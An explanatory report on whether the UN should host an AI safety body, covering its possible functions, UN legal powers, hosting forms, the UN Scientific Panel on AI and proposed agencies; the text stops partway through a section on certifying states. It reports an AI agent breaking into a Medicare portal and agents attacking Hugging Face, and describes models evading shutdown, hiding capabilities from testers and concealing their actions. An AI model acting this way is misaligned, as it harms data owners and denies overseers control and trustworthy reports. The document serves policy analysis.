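# Should the United Nations host an AI safety body, and what would it need?

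## What would an AI safety body do, and what does it mean for the UN to host one?

An international AI safety body is a proposed institution that would assess, test, set standards for or verify advanced AI systems on behalf of many governments, to reduce serious harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that academics, companies and political leaders, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, began in mid-2023 to propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety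 Framework* (2026).

The first reason to act internationally is that companies in the United States and China build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), and a failure at one of those companies can do damage in other countries. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to the US company OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get at non-public data on one Australian website, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August but told the Australian agency concerned only on 10 September, twelve weeks after the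 event. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, so the harm was small. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

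Some governments already have a partial answer in national AI institutes, which test advanced AI models. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examine frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argued in a July 2026 opinion article that the other 191 UN members should have access to the same safety assurance as these two countries, and that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. But having an institute doesn't guarantee being told anything. Australia has one, and it learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

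### Six functions, and what each one needs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight possible functions for international AI institutions. Some, such as building frontier models or controlling the supply of chips, go well beyond safety checks. The paper does not separately list incident reporting or emergency response, which the events of 2026 made urgent. Six functions matter for a safety body, and their requirements differ greatly.

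Scientific assessment means gathering the evidence on what AI systems can do and how they fail, and writing a report that states how sure experts are of it. On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom the General Assembly had appointed in February, issued a short brief on AI agents after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that people can lose control of an AI system when it has a goal they did not intend, it can act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. He said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. Experts with a small staff can do this work without legal powers or secret information, but they can then assess only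 what companies and governments choose to disclose.

Evaluation is hands-on testing of a particular model for dangerous capabilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. It produces a report on that model, ideally before release. The access needed depends on the model. Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released chatbot in a local language. The Panel encouraged such testing in a second brief in November 2026; according to allAfrica, models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in languages ranging from African languages to Caribbean creoles. But the agent in the Medicare case was an internal system without the usual safeguards of public models, so testers who saw only OpenAI's public products would not have encountered it. To evaluate such systems, a body needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access, secure computers, and staff whom the company and its home government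 will trust with secrets. The report itself can be sensitive, for example if it describes how well a model attacks computer networks.

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to run a test, what to record and which result counts as a pass. It can also set a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which agreed duties or consultations begin. Writing a standard requires experts, many of them from industry. Getting companies to follow it can require law or commercial pressure, and Ho and colleagues found that the AI standards of 2023 had little oversight or certification behind them. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, argued in September 2026 that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements.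 In his message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron described one way governments could apply pressure, by making acceptance of agreed safety principles a condition of access to their markets.

Incident reporting produces alerts and, over time, a record others can learn from. The public AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, with a few lines on what the agent did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its entry *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) describes a service failure and explains why it does not meet the monitor's definition of harm. Collections like these draw on information that is already public. A system that gave governments early warning would have to take in confidential reports from companies, including reports of near misses. Guterres mentioned near misses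 at Bridgetown, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Companies can volunteer such reports, but only a law can require them. OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that people did not intend (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The Australian government was considering mandatory reporting in October, and OpenAI said it would welcome it. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known of the Medicare breach in June, so no reporting duty could have produced a warning then. But a duty to report within three days of discovery would have informed the Australian government nearly four weeks sooner.

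Verification is checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state or company does what it has agreed to do. Inspectors report compliance, a breach, or that they cannot tell. Suppose governments agreed that no company would train a model above a certain size without testing it first. Inspectors would need to know where the large data centres are, what runs on them, and whether anyone has left a site off the list. IAEA inspectors do comparable work on nuclear material through routine visits, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the agency may also start special inspections when it judges its information insufficient. Verification makes the heaviest demands of the six. It requires experts, a legal right of entry, secret information, access to models or the machines that run them, and a prior commitment precise enough to check. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring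 across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, although they thought the major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

The last function is to bring states together in an emergency. The body would get the right people into a meeting within hours, which might lead to a joint warning or a request for help. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to nuclear safety treaties that serve this purpose, the IAEA's conventions on early notification of an accident and on assistance after one. A convener can manage without access to models, but it needs technical advice, facts from the company or government involved, and an up-to-date list of whom to call. Such a list could help avoid delays like the one that occurred when OpenAI sent its message about Medicare to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours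 later. Many countries, though, have nobody to call. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, put the number of incident-response teams at about 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

### What the UN can order, and whom

Several of these functions need legal powers, and the UN has fewer of them than its prominence suggests. The United Nations Charter, its 1945 founding treaty, divides those powers among the UN's main organs.

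All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly can make binding decisions within the UN, where it approves the budget, divides the expenses among members and creates subsidiary organs, but it can only make recommendations to governments. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any member can propose a resolution on AI at any time. The United States and China have each sponsored one.

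If the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution calling on every frontier developer to open its models to UN testers, neither the United States nor OpenAI would have a legal duty to comply. Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter only let the Assembly make recommendations. The Charter also binds only member states, so OpenAI would still answer to the laws of the countries where it operates. Article 2(7) gives the UN no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and governments would readily claim that inspecting private companies is one of them. Developers would be legally required to open their models only if Congress, or another legislature with jurisdiction over the company, wrote the same demand into law. A resolution might encourage that, and companies might comply to protect their reputations.

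Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to international peace, it can require measures such as cutting economic relations or communications, and the rule against UN intervention in domestic matters does not prevent enforcement. In principle, the Council could order a government to admit inspectors to an AI laboratory. The decision would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, so the United States and China, the two countries with the most to inspect, could each block it. If the order passed, the government would still have to impose it on the company.

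The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, the Secretariat, but cannot give orders to anyone outside it. He can propose, mediate and publish, and Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten peace, which could include a sufficiently grave AI incident. Guterres used this kind of influence at the Bridgetown summit, about five weeks before the end of his term. The summit did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules.

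### Five forms of hosting

Hosting is the legal and administrative tie between a body and the UN. The body may be a UN department, or it may be largely independent and only send the UN a report once a year.

The body's tie to the UN also determines where its money comes from. An assessed contribution is the share of a budget that each member state is legally bound to pay. The General Assembly sets the shares for the UN's own budget. Under Article 19 of the United Nations Charter, a state that owes at least two full years' dues loses its Assembly vote, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. A voluntary contribution is money that a state, foundation or company chooses to give, often for a stated purpose. Donors can start or stop giving without a budget vote by the whole membership. Voluntary funding also creates a conflict of interest if the donors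 include companies whose AI models the body tests.

| Form | Who creates it | Who can join | Who appoints its head | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office in the UN Secretariat | The Secretary-General, within a mandate and budget from the General Assembly | Nobody joins; the staff serve all UN members | The Secretary-General | The regular budget (the UN's yearly core budget, from assessed contributions), often with voluntary money |
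| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | The Assembly, by resolution | All UN members, or a smaller group that the Assembly chooses | Whoever the resolution names, often the Secretary-General | The regular budget, voluntary contributions or both |
| Autonomous related organisation, such as the IAEA | States, by a treaty of their own | States that accept the treaty and win admission | Its own governing bodies; at the IAEA, the board with the approval of the full membership | Its own members, through assessed contributions, plus voluntary money |
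| Specialised agency, such as the ITU | States, by treaty, followed by an agreement with the UN | States that accept the agency's treaty | Its own assembly or council | Its own members, through assessed contributions, plus voluntary money |
| Outside body that reports to the UN | Its founders, by treaty, informal agreement or national law | Whomever the founders admit | The founders or their board | The founders and any donors they accept |

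The first two forms are the quickest to set up, because no parliament has to ratify anything. In September 2024 an advisory body convened by Guterres proposed a small AI office in the Secretariat. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* describes the office's purpose as supporting and coordinating the advisory body's other proposals, which is very different from testing models. The General Assembly created the Panel by resolution in August 2025. But the Assembly cannot give an office or organ it creates any power over states that it lacks itself. Such a body can invite a company to submit a model, but the company can decline.

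A treaty overcomes that limit for the states that accept it. They can promise to admit inspectors or report incidents, then pass laws that make their companies cooperate. But a treaty takes time, and any state can stay out. Treaty bodies can still grow large. The IAEA has 178 member states, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

The difference between the IAEA's status and that of a specialised agency matters for an AI body. Specialised agencies come under the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ for development and social questions, and Article 57 of the United Nations Charter describes their fields as economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related ones. The IAEA reports to the General Assembly and, where peace and security are at stake, to the Security Council. A body that writes testing standards would fit well among the specialised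 agencies, while one that inspects data centres for signs that rival powers have broken an agreement has more in common with the IAEA. The UN has little control over either kind of body. The General Assembly may examine a specialised agency's administrative budget, for instance, but can only make recommendations about it.

A body outside the UN gives its founders the most freedom. They can keep it small, admit only governments they trust with secrets, and hire whom they like. The UN gets a report and a chance to discuss it.

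### Matching function to form

Precedent does not settle which form a body with a given function should take. Ho and colleagues cite three models for a single organisation that would set AI standards and perhaps monitor compliance: the International Civil Aviation Organization, which is a UN specialised agency; the IAEA, which is not one; and the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments outside the UN that sets rules against money laundering. Whether the UN should host an AI safety body varies across the combinations of form and function in the following table.

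| Function | Office or organ inside the UN | Related organisation or specialised agency with its own treaty | Outside body that reports to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Feasible without new powers; the Panel does it | Feasible, but a treaty adds years and little authority | Feasible; states outside the group may distrust the findings |
| Evaluation | Public models, and others that developers volunteer | Can reach unreleased models if members' laws require access | Closest to what national AI institutes do; few states take part |
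| Technical standards | Can recommend them | Good fit for a specialised agency; members can agree to apply them | Feasible; industry bodies already write some |
| Incident reporting | A voluntary clearing house | Can make reporting a duty for members | Covers the founders; others learn what the founders share |
| Verification | Only by invitation, unless the Security Council orders it | Strongest legal basis, best suited to the IAEA's status, and limited to members | Feasible among founders that accept inspection |
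| Emergency convening | Existing powers suffice to call a meeting | Adds duties to notify and to assist | Quick among founders; no standing to summon the rest |

Two proposals can both count as "UN" proposals and still differ widely. Accascina wants a small evaluation unit that would use the UN's existing computing centre and invite laboratories to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington. The UN could set up the unit by its own decision, but the unit would depend on the companies' goodwill from the start. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Robinson's plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the UN would convene but whose founding the United States and China would have to negotiate between themselves, with 2028 as the target. A government could consistently back the unit and reject the agency, or hold that the unit is too weak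 to be worth funding and that only the agency would do. One host also does not have to take on all six functions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds several proposals that borrow different functions from different institutions, on the view that no existing institution is right to copy whole.

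## What has the UN already set up, and what can it not do?

The UN has set up a scientific panel to carry out one of the six functions, scientific assessment, and a global dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments discuss the results. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023, proposed both in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), along with the small AI office mentioned earlier. Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes as the first universal agreement between governments on digital cooperation and AI governance. They then took eleven months to settle the terms for both.

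| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | The Advisory Body meets and publishes its proposals |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which creates the Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| 25 September 2025 | The UN launches the Dialogue in New York and opens applications for the Panel |
| February 2026 | Guterres proposes 40 members and the Assembly appoints them |
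| 3 March 2026 | The Panel meets for the first time |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6 and 7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | The Panel publishes its first thematic brief |
| May 2027 | Second Dialogue due, in New York, with the next annual report |
| From September 2027 | The Assembly reviews the Compact and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue |

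Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles in those eleven months and adopted a vague resolution instead. The intergovernmental panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI Panel has no such plenary, and the resolution set out no process for writing the rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Guterres left the rules to the panel's members, telling them at their first meeting that they would establish their working methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment within a few months, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions,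 Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

### What resolution 79/325 permits

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel the task of writing scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the Panel can tell governments that developers' safety tests are unreliable but cannot tell them to require independent ones. The restriction to existing research is the tighter limit for a safety body, because the Panel can compare the tests that others have published on a model but has no mandate to run its own.

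The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. The resolution's selection criteria are expertise in AI and related fields and a balance of regions, sexes and levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN employees cannot serve, but employees of AI companies can. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first Panel, and the 40 appointed come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The United States and China build most frontier models, and together they supply a tenth of the Panel.

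The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it voted on the list of names, as Euronews (2026) reported on 13 February. Guterres said the Panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity.

Once appointed, the members have a good deal of freedom. No government or UN official has to approve what they write, and they elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

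The resolution excludes military matters from the work of both the Panel and the Dialogue. When Guterres presented the list of members in February 2026, a reporter asked how the Panel would deal with AI in war zones such as Gaza. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he hoped the Panel would help clarify how armed forces use the technology. The Assembly had already ruled that out, so the Panel's first report leaves aside military AI and autonomous weapons. It also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside the Panel's mandate where the military is involved. This boundary is awkward for a body concerned with frontier models, because hospitals and armies can use the same model.

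The Dialogue has even less power than the Panel. It lasts up to two days a year, alongside an existing UN conference, and brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It covers subjects including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in national capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance. This is the closest the Dialogue comes to negotiation, and the resulting understandings will feed into the review of the Compact.

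That review also determines how long the arrangement lasts. The UN calls the Panel a standing mechanism, and its members serve until early 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue at the session that opens in September 2027. Guterres will have left by then. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next Secretary-General critical. One practical reason is that the new Secretary-General will draw up any new list of 40 people for the Panel.

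An annual report is slow for a field in which developers release new models every few weeks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a response to an early draft of the resolution, proposed that each of the Panel's working groups report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent topics. Governments kept the single annual report but allowed the thematic briefs, and the Panel soon used one to respond to an incident.

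### What the Panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Safety is part of the report, but its seven fields also include the economy, health and education, human rights and child safety.

The main safety finding is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone can measure or govern them. One problem is that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Several developers have set their own risk thresholds for restricting a model's release, but no outsider verifies them.

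The tests are also becoming less useful. A model may have memorised the published answers during training. Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them, so these cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can recognise when they are being tested. The Panel warned that, because models can also deceive, one might hide a dangerous skill from its testers, with or without a person's instructions. Agents are harder still to test because they use tools over long tasks and can interact with one another in ways that a test of a single agent would miss.

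The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and cited laboratory experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to make a biological weapon, but the Panel could not say how large that risk is. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence on how well they work in practice. Claims about what any new institution could achieve should therefore be cautious too.

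Ressa told reporters that the members were cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Panel took its evidence from other people's work, as its mandate requires. Its chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute. For the pace of progress, it cites researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests models, who measured the length of software tasks that an agent can complete. It relies repeatedly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is Bengio. For some of its material on cyberattacks, it had to cite Anthropic, the company that developed the Mythos model under discussion.

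The first thematic brief covers the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It is best known for Bengio's three conditions for losing control of an AI system, but it also makes a wider argument, described in the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson of the attack was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, tighter restrictions on an agent may not be enough, because a more capable agent could understand them and plan around them.

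The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It separates what the attack showed from what more capable agents might do later. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy. In the UN, the Security Council is responsible for collective security, so this cautious suggestion implies a larger role than the Panel's civilian mandate allows.

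Bengio made a similar distinction at an event in New York on the day the brief came out. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he wanted scientists to separate what they know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree.

### Staff and money

The Assembly created the Panel without giving it a budget. It asked the Secretary-General to supply staff "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies, banks and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which should be public. The wording does not exclude AI developers as donors.

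At the February press conference, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting read the clause on existing resources back to Guterres and pointed out that there were none. He said the UN was talking about both holding a dialogue on AI and running out of money in July. Guterres replied that he was sure of finding funds for a purpose of such global interest, but he named no sum or donor. He also expected member states to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules. Asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he said it was a matter of obligation, not confidence.

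At the end of the preliminary report, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and contributions in kind, and states that the Panel could not have done its work without them. By the secretariat's account, existing resources were therefore not enough. The acknowledgement gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out from it how much the Panel costs per year or what share each donor covers.

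The staff list has 21 names. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, is the coordinator. Eight others come from his office, including two who handle fundraising and logistics. The UN University supplied three people to help with drafting and editing. The remaining nine, listed as rapporteurs, come from the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), the UN human rights office, the industrial development organisation and the peacekeeping department. Gill's office coordinates the work even though governments, according to Oweke, were unwilling to leave the secretariat to it and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN.

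This is a reasonable staff for producing a report. Nobody on the list has the job of testing a model.

### The dispute over independence

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of either governments or industry. But they said in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that they had no evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

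Their worry that governments could filter the Panel's findings, as they do when they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, has at least a partial answer. The UN says the Panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval. According to the preliminary report, the Panel had full discretion over the content, and those who helped draft it took instructions on substance only from the Panel. The members have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to accept instructions from any government or other source. But governments still choose the members, and the date of the Dialogue sets the Panel's deadline.

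The complaint about industry ties is harder to answer. Joëlle Barral, a member from France, is a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, from Ethiopia, works at a Microsoft laboratory, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. People who understand frontier models often work for the companies that build them, and a panel that excluded them all would know less. The usual remedy is to publish each member's interests and keep members away from subjects in which they have an interest. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and, if appointed, throughout their terms. It does not require anyone to publish those disclosures, and it creates no committee to act on them. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations in the report. They compare this with the European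 Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database.

At the New York event in September, a journalist asked about former AI company employees who had warned of human extinction, and Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, made a similar point. But a listener who knew who Barral's employer was could reasonably wonder about her motives, and would have no published declaration of interests to check.

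The Umeå researchers also objected that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems, then relies on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This objection is weaker for evidence from Epoch AI and METR, which do not build frontier models and so provide a check on the companies, though an imperfect one. It is stronger for the Mythos material, because few people outside Anthropic had access to the model. A panel that can only read existing research cannot avoid this problem, but it could state how far it trusts each kind of source.

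Their objection to the Panel's handling of disagreement is also fair. In its report, the Panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, though the resolution does not require this. The report then presents a broad consensus and notes that no member need endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings divided the 40 members or why. The researchers linked this to the Panel's choice of priorities. They thought that frontier AI and catastrophic risk got more room than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. They asked the Panel to publish its method for ranking topics and settling disputes, and asked governments to pay through a common pool so that no donor's money could be matched to a particular report.

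On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN had already argued, in its standing explanation of the Panel's work, that mandatory disclosure and service in a personal capacity keep the Panel's advice impartial. But disclosures made only to the UN cannot reassure anyone outside it. Four days before the article, the Panel had published a brief that used an OpenAI failure to question how the whole industry trains its agents. This is some evidence that the ties did not silence the Panel, but it cannot replace public declarations of interest.

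The ITU has also brought technology executives into a separate UN body. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that the agency was convening an AI for Good Global Commission, which would first meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue. Its co-chairs are Rwandan President Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. Amazon's chief executive is a member. The commission has no part in the Panel's reports, but the ITU also helps to staff the Panel, so outsiders may find it hard to distinguish the two bodies.

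### A laboratory, access and incident reports

Even if its members' declarations of interest raised no concerns, the Panel would lack the means to check a developer's claims. The UN has no laboratory for testing frontier models, and the Panel explains why one would be costly. Examiners are moving from fixed lists of questions to simulated environments in which a model must carry out a task, and few organisations have invested enough to build them. The General Assembly could set up a laboratory and could change the Panel's mandate to let it commission tests, but it would then have to find the money and the engineers.

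The UN also has no right of access to models. Some of the most promising methods for checking a model, for example for whether it is being honest, require data on its internal activity while it works. Ordinary users never see this data. The Panel concluded that outsiders could check closed models in this way only if developers gave trusted evaluators deeper access. Resolution 79/325 does not oblige developers to do so, and the Assembly could not oblige them by amending it.

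Most governments could not use such access if they had it. The Panel found that even advanced economies mostly lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, and it suggested building national and regional AI safety institutes. It mentioned Guterres's proposal for a Global Fund on AI, which would help countries pool money, computing power and talent. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* questions how much independence such investment would give countries, since their new data centres may still run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI models. For now, the resolution only encourages UN agencies to use their existing resources to help countries build capacity.

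No state or company is required to report AI incidents to the UN. In its September brief, the Panel cited incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a practice to learn from. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems on its market to report serious incidents, but those reports will go to European authorities. OpenAI had no obligation to send the UN a copy when it notified organisations of incidents involving its agents in 2026.

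## What kinds of international body have been proposed?

Researchers and UN advisers have proposed bodies ranging from a small coordinating office in New York to a treaty organisation with inspectors inside data centres. Most of these designs date from 2023 to 2025. Governments took up the idea in September 2026 but used much vaguer wording, so the older designs are still the best guide to what an AI safety body would do day to day.

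### An office now, an agency perhaps later

The most modest design came from Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI. In its press release on the body's final report, the United Nations described the proposals as including "light institutional mechanisms" to complement existing efforts. The body had 39 members from 33 countries and was given twelve months from October 2023 to do its work, according to *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

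One of these was the AI office in the Secretariat. It would advise the Secretary-General on everything to do with AI and coordinate the report's other proposals, which included an exchange for AI standards and a global fund, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. Governments later asked Guterres to submit a plan for an office, according to slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The nearest equivalent today is Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

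The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* discusses the possibility of an international AI agency. The Advisory Body did not recommend one in 2024, but it thought that governments might have to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

### Four models from 2023

Ho and colleagues wrote their paper in July 2023, two years before the General Assembly created the Panel. The group of eleven included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sorted their eight functions into four model institutions and left open whether any of these should be new or develop from an existing organisation, so none of the four has a fixed tie to the UN.

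Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would seek agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The UN has since built something close to this. Ho and colleagues expected such a commission to struggle, partly because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023. By comparison, a recent assessment by the UN's climate panel had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. They also noted that broad political representation could make meaningful scientific consensus harder to reach, and thought that smaller, less formal panels of advisers might keep up better with the field.

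Their Advanced AI Governance Organization is closest to what most people mean by an AI safety body. Governments would join it, possibly alongside companies and civil society groups. It would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. The lightest form of checking is self-reporting, which governments already do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could also examine each country's rules and how well the country enforces them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them.

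They also worried about speed. International standards take a long time to write, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and available to everyone. They suggested that a small group of states with frontier developers or relevant expertise might have to act first on urgent risks. Such a group can decide quickly but may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

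A third institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and makes it available to countries that lack it. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, which funds vaccines for low-income countries. It would contribute to safety mostly by giving governments an incentive to accept strict rules, since those that did would get access to its models. Experts could also use the models to study threats early, or to find and fix security holes in critical infrastructure. But the most capable models are also the easiest to misuse, so distributing them widely may spread the danger the body was supposed to reduce. Many countries would also need education and infrastructure before they could benefit much from access.

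### A joint laboratory on the pattern of CERN

The remaining model, the AI Safety Project, would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and advanced AI models for safety research. Ho and colleagues compare it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Governments founded CERN by treaty with UNESCO's help, but it is not part of the UN, and an AI laboratory could have the same status.

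This kind of body would produce research, safety techniques and better tests, but would have no power over states or companies. The Panel, which has to rely on existing research, could then draw on evidence that no company had paid for.

The comparison with CERN is weakest on access to the technology being studied. CERN owns the accelerators its physicists use, but the most capable AI models belong to companies. The laboratory would have to persuade those companies to share their models or pay to train its own. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that staying at the cutting edge already required significant funding. They also doubted whether it was worth taking safety researchers away from frontier developers, where researchers can work directly on the newest systems.

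### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify that a country's AI rules meet an international standard and that the country enforces them. The IAIO would never have to inspect a model itself. ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (the UN's shipping agency) and the Financial Action Task Force work in a similar way. Countries that failed certification would lose trade. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) summarises the plan. One of the standards would require members to ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and another could stop members from exporting specialised chips to those countries.

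Two invented states show how this would work. Meridia develops frontier models and exports cars that run on them. Castora buys many of those cars and is a founding member of the IAIO. The founders agree that an independent evaluator must test every frontier model before release, that developers must report serious incidents, and that a regulator must be able to stop a release. The IAIO then sends assessors to Meridia. They find a good law on testing, but the regulator has four employees and has never checked a test, so the IAIO refuses the certificate.

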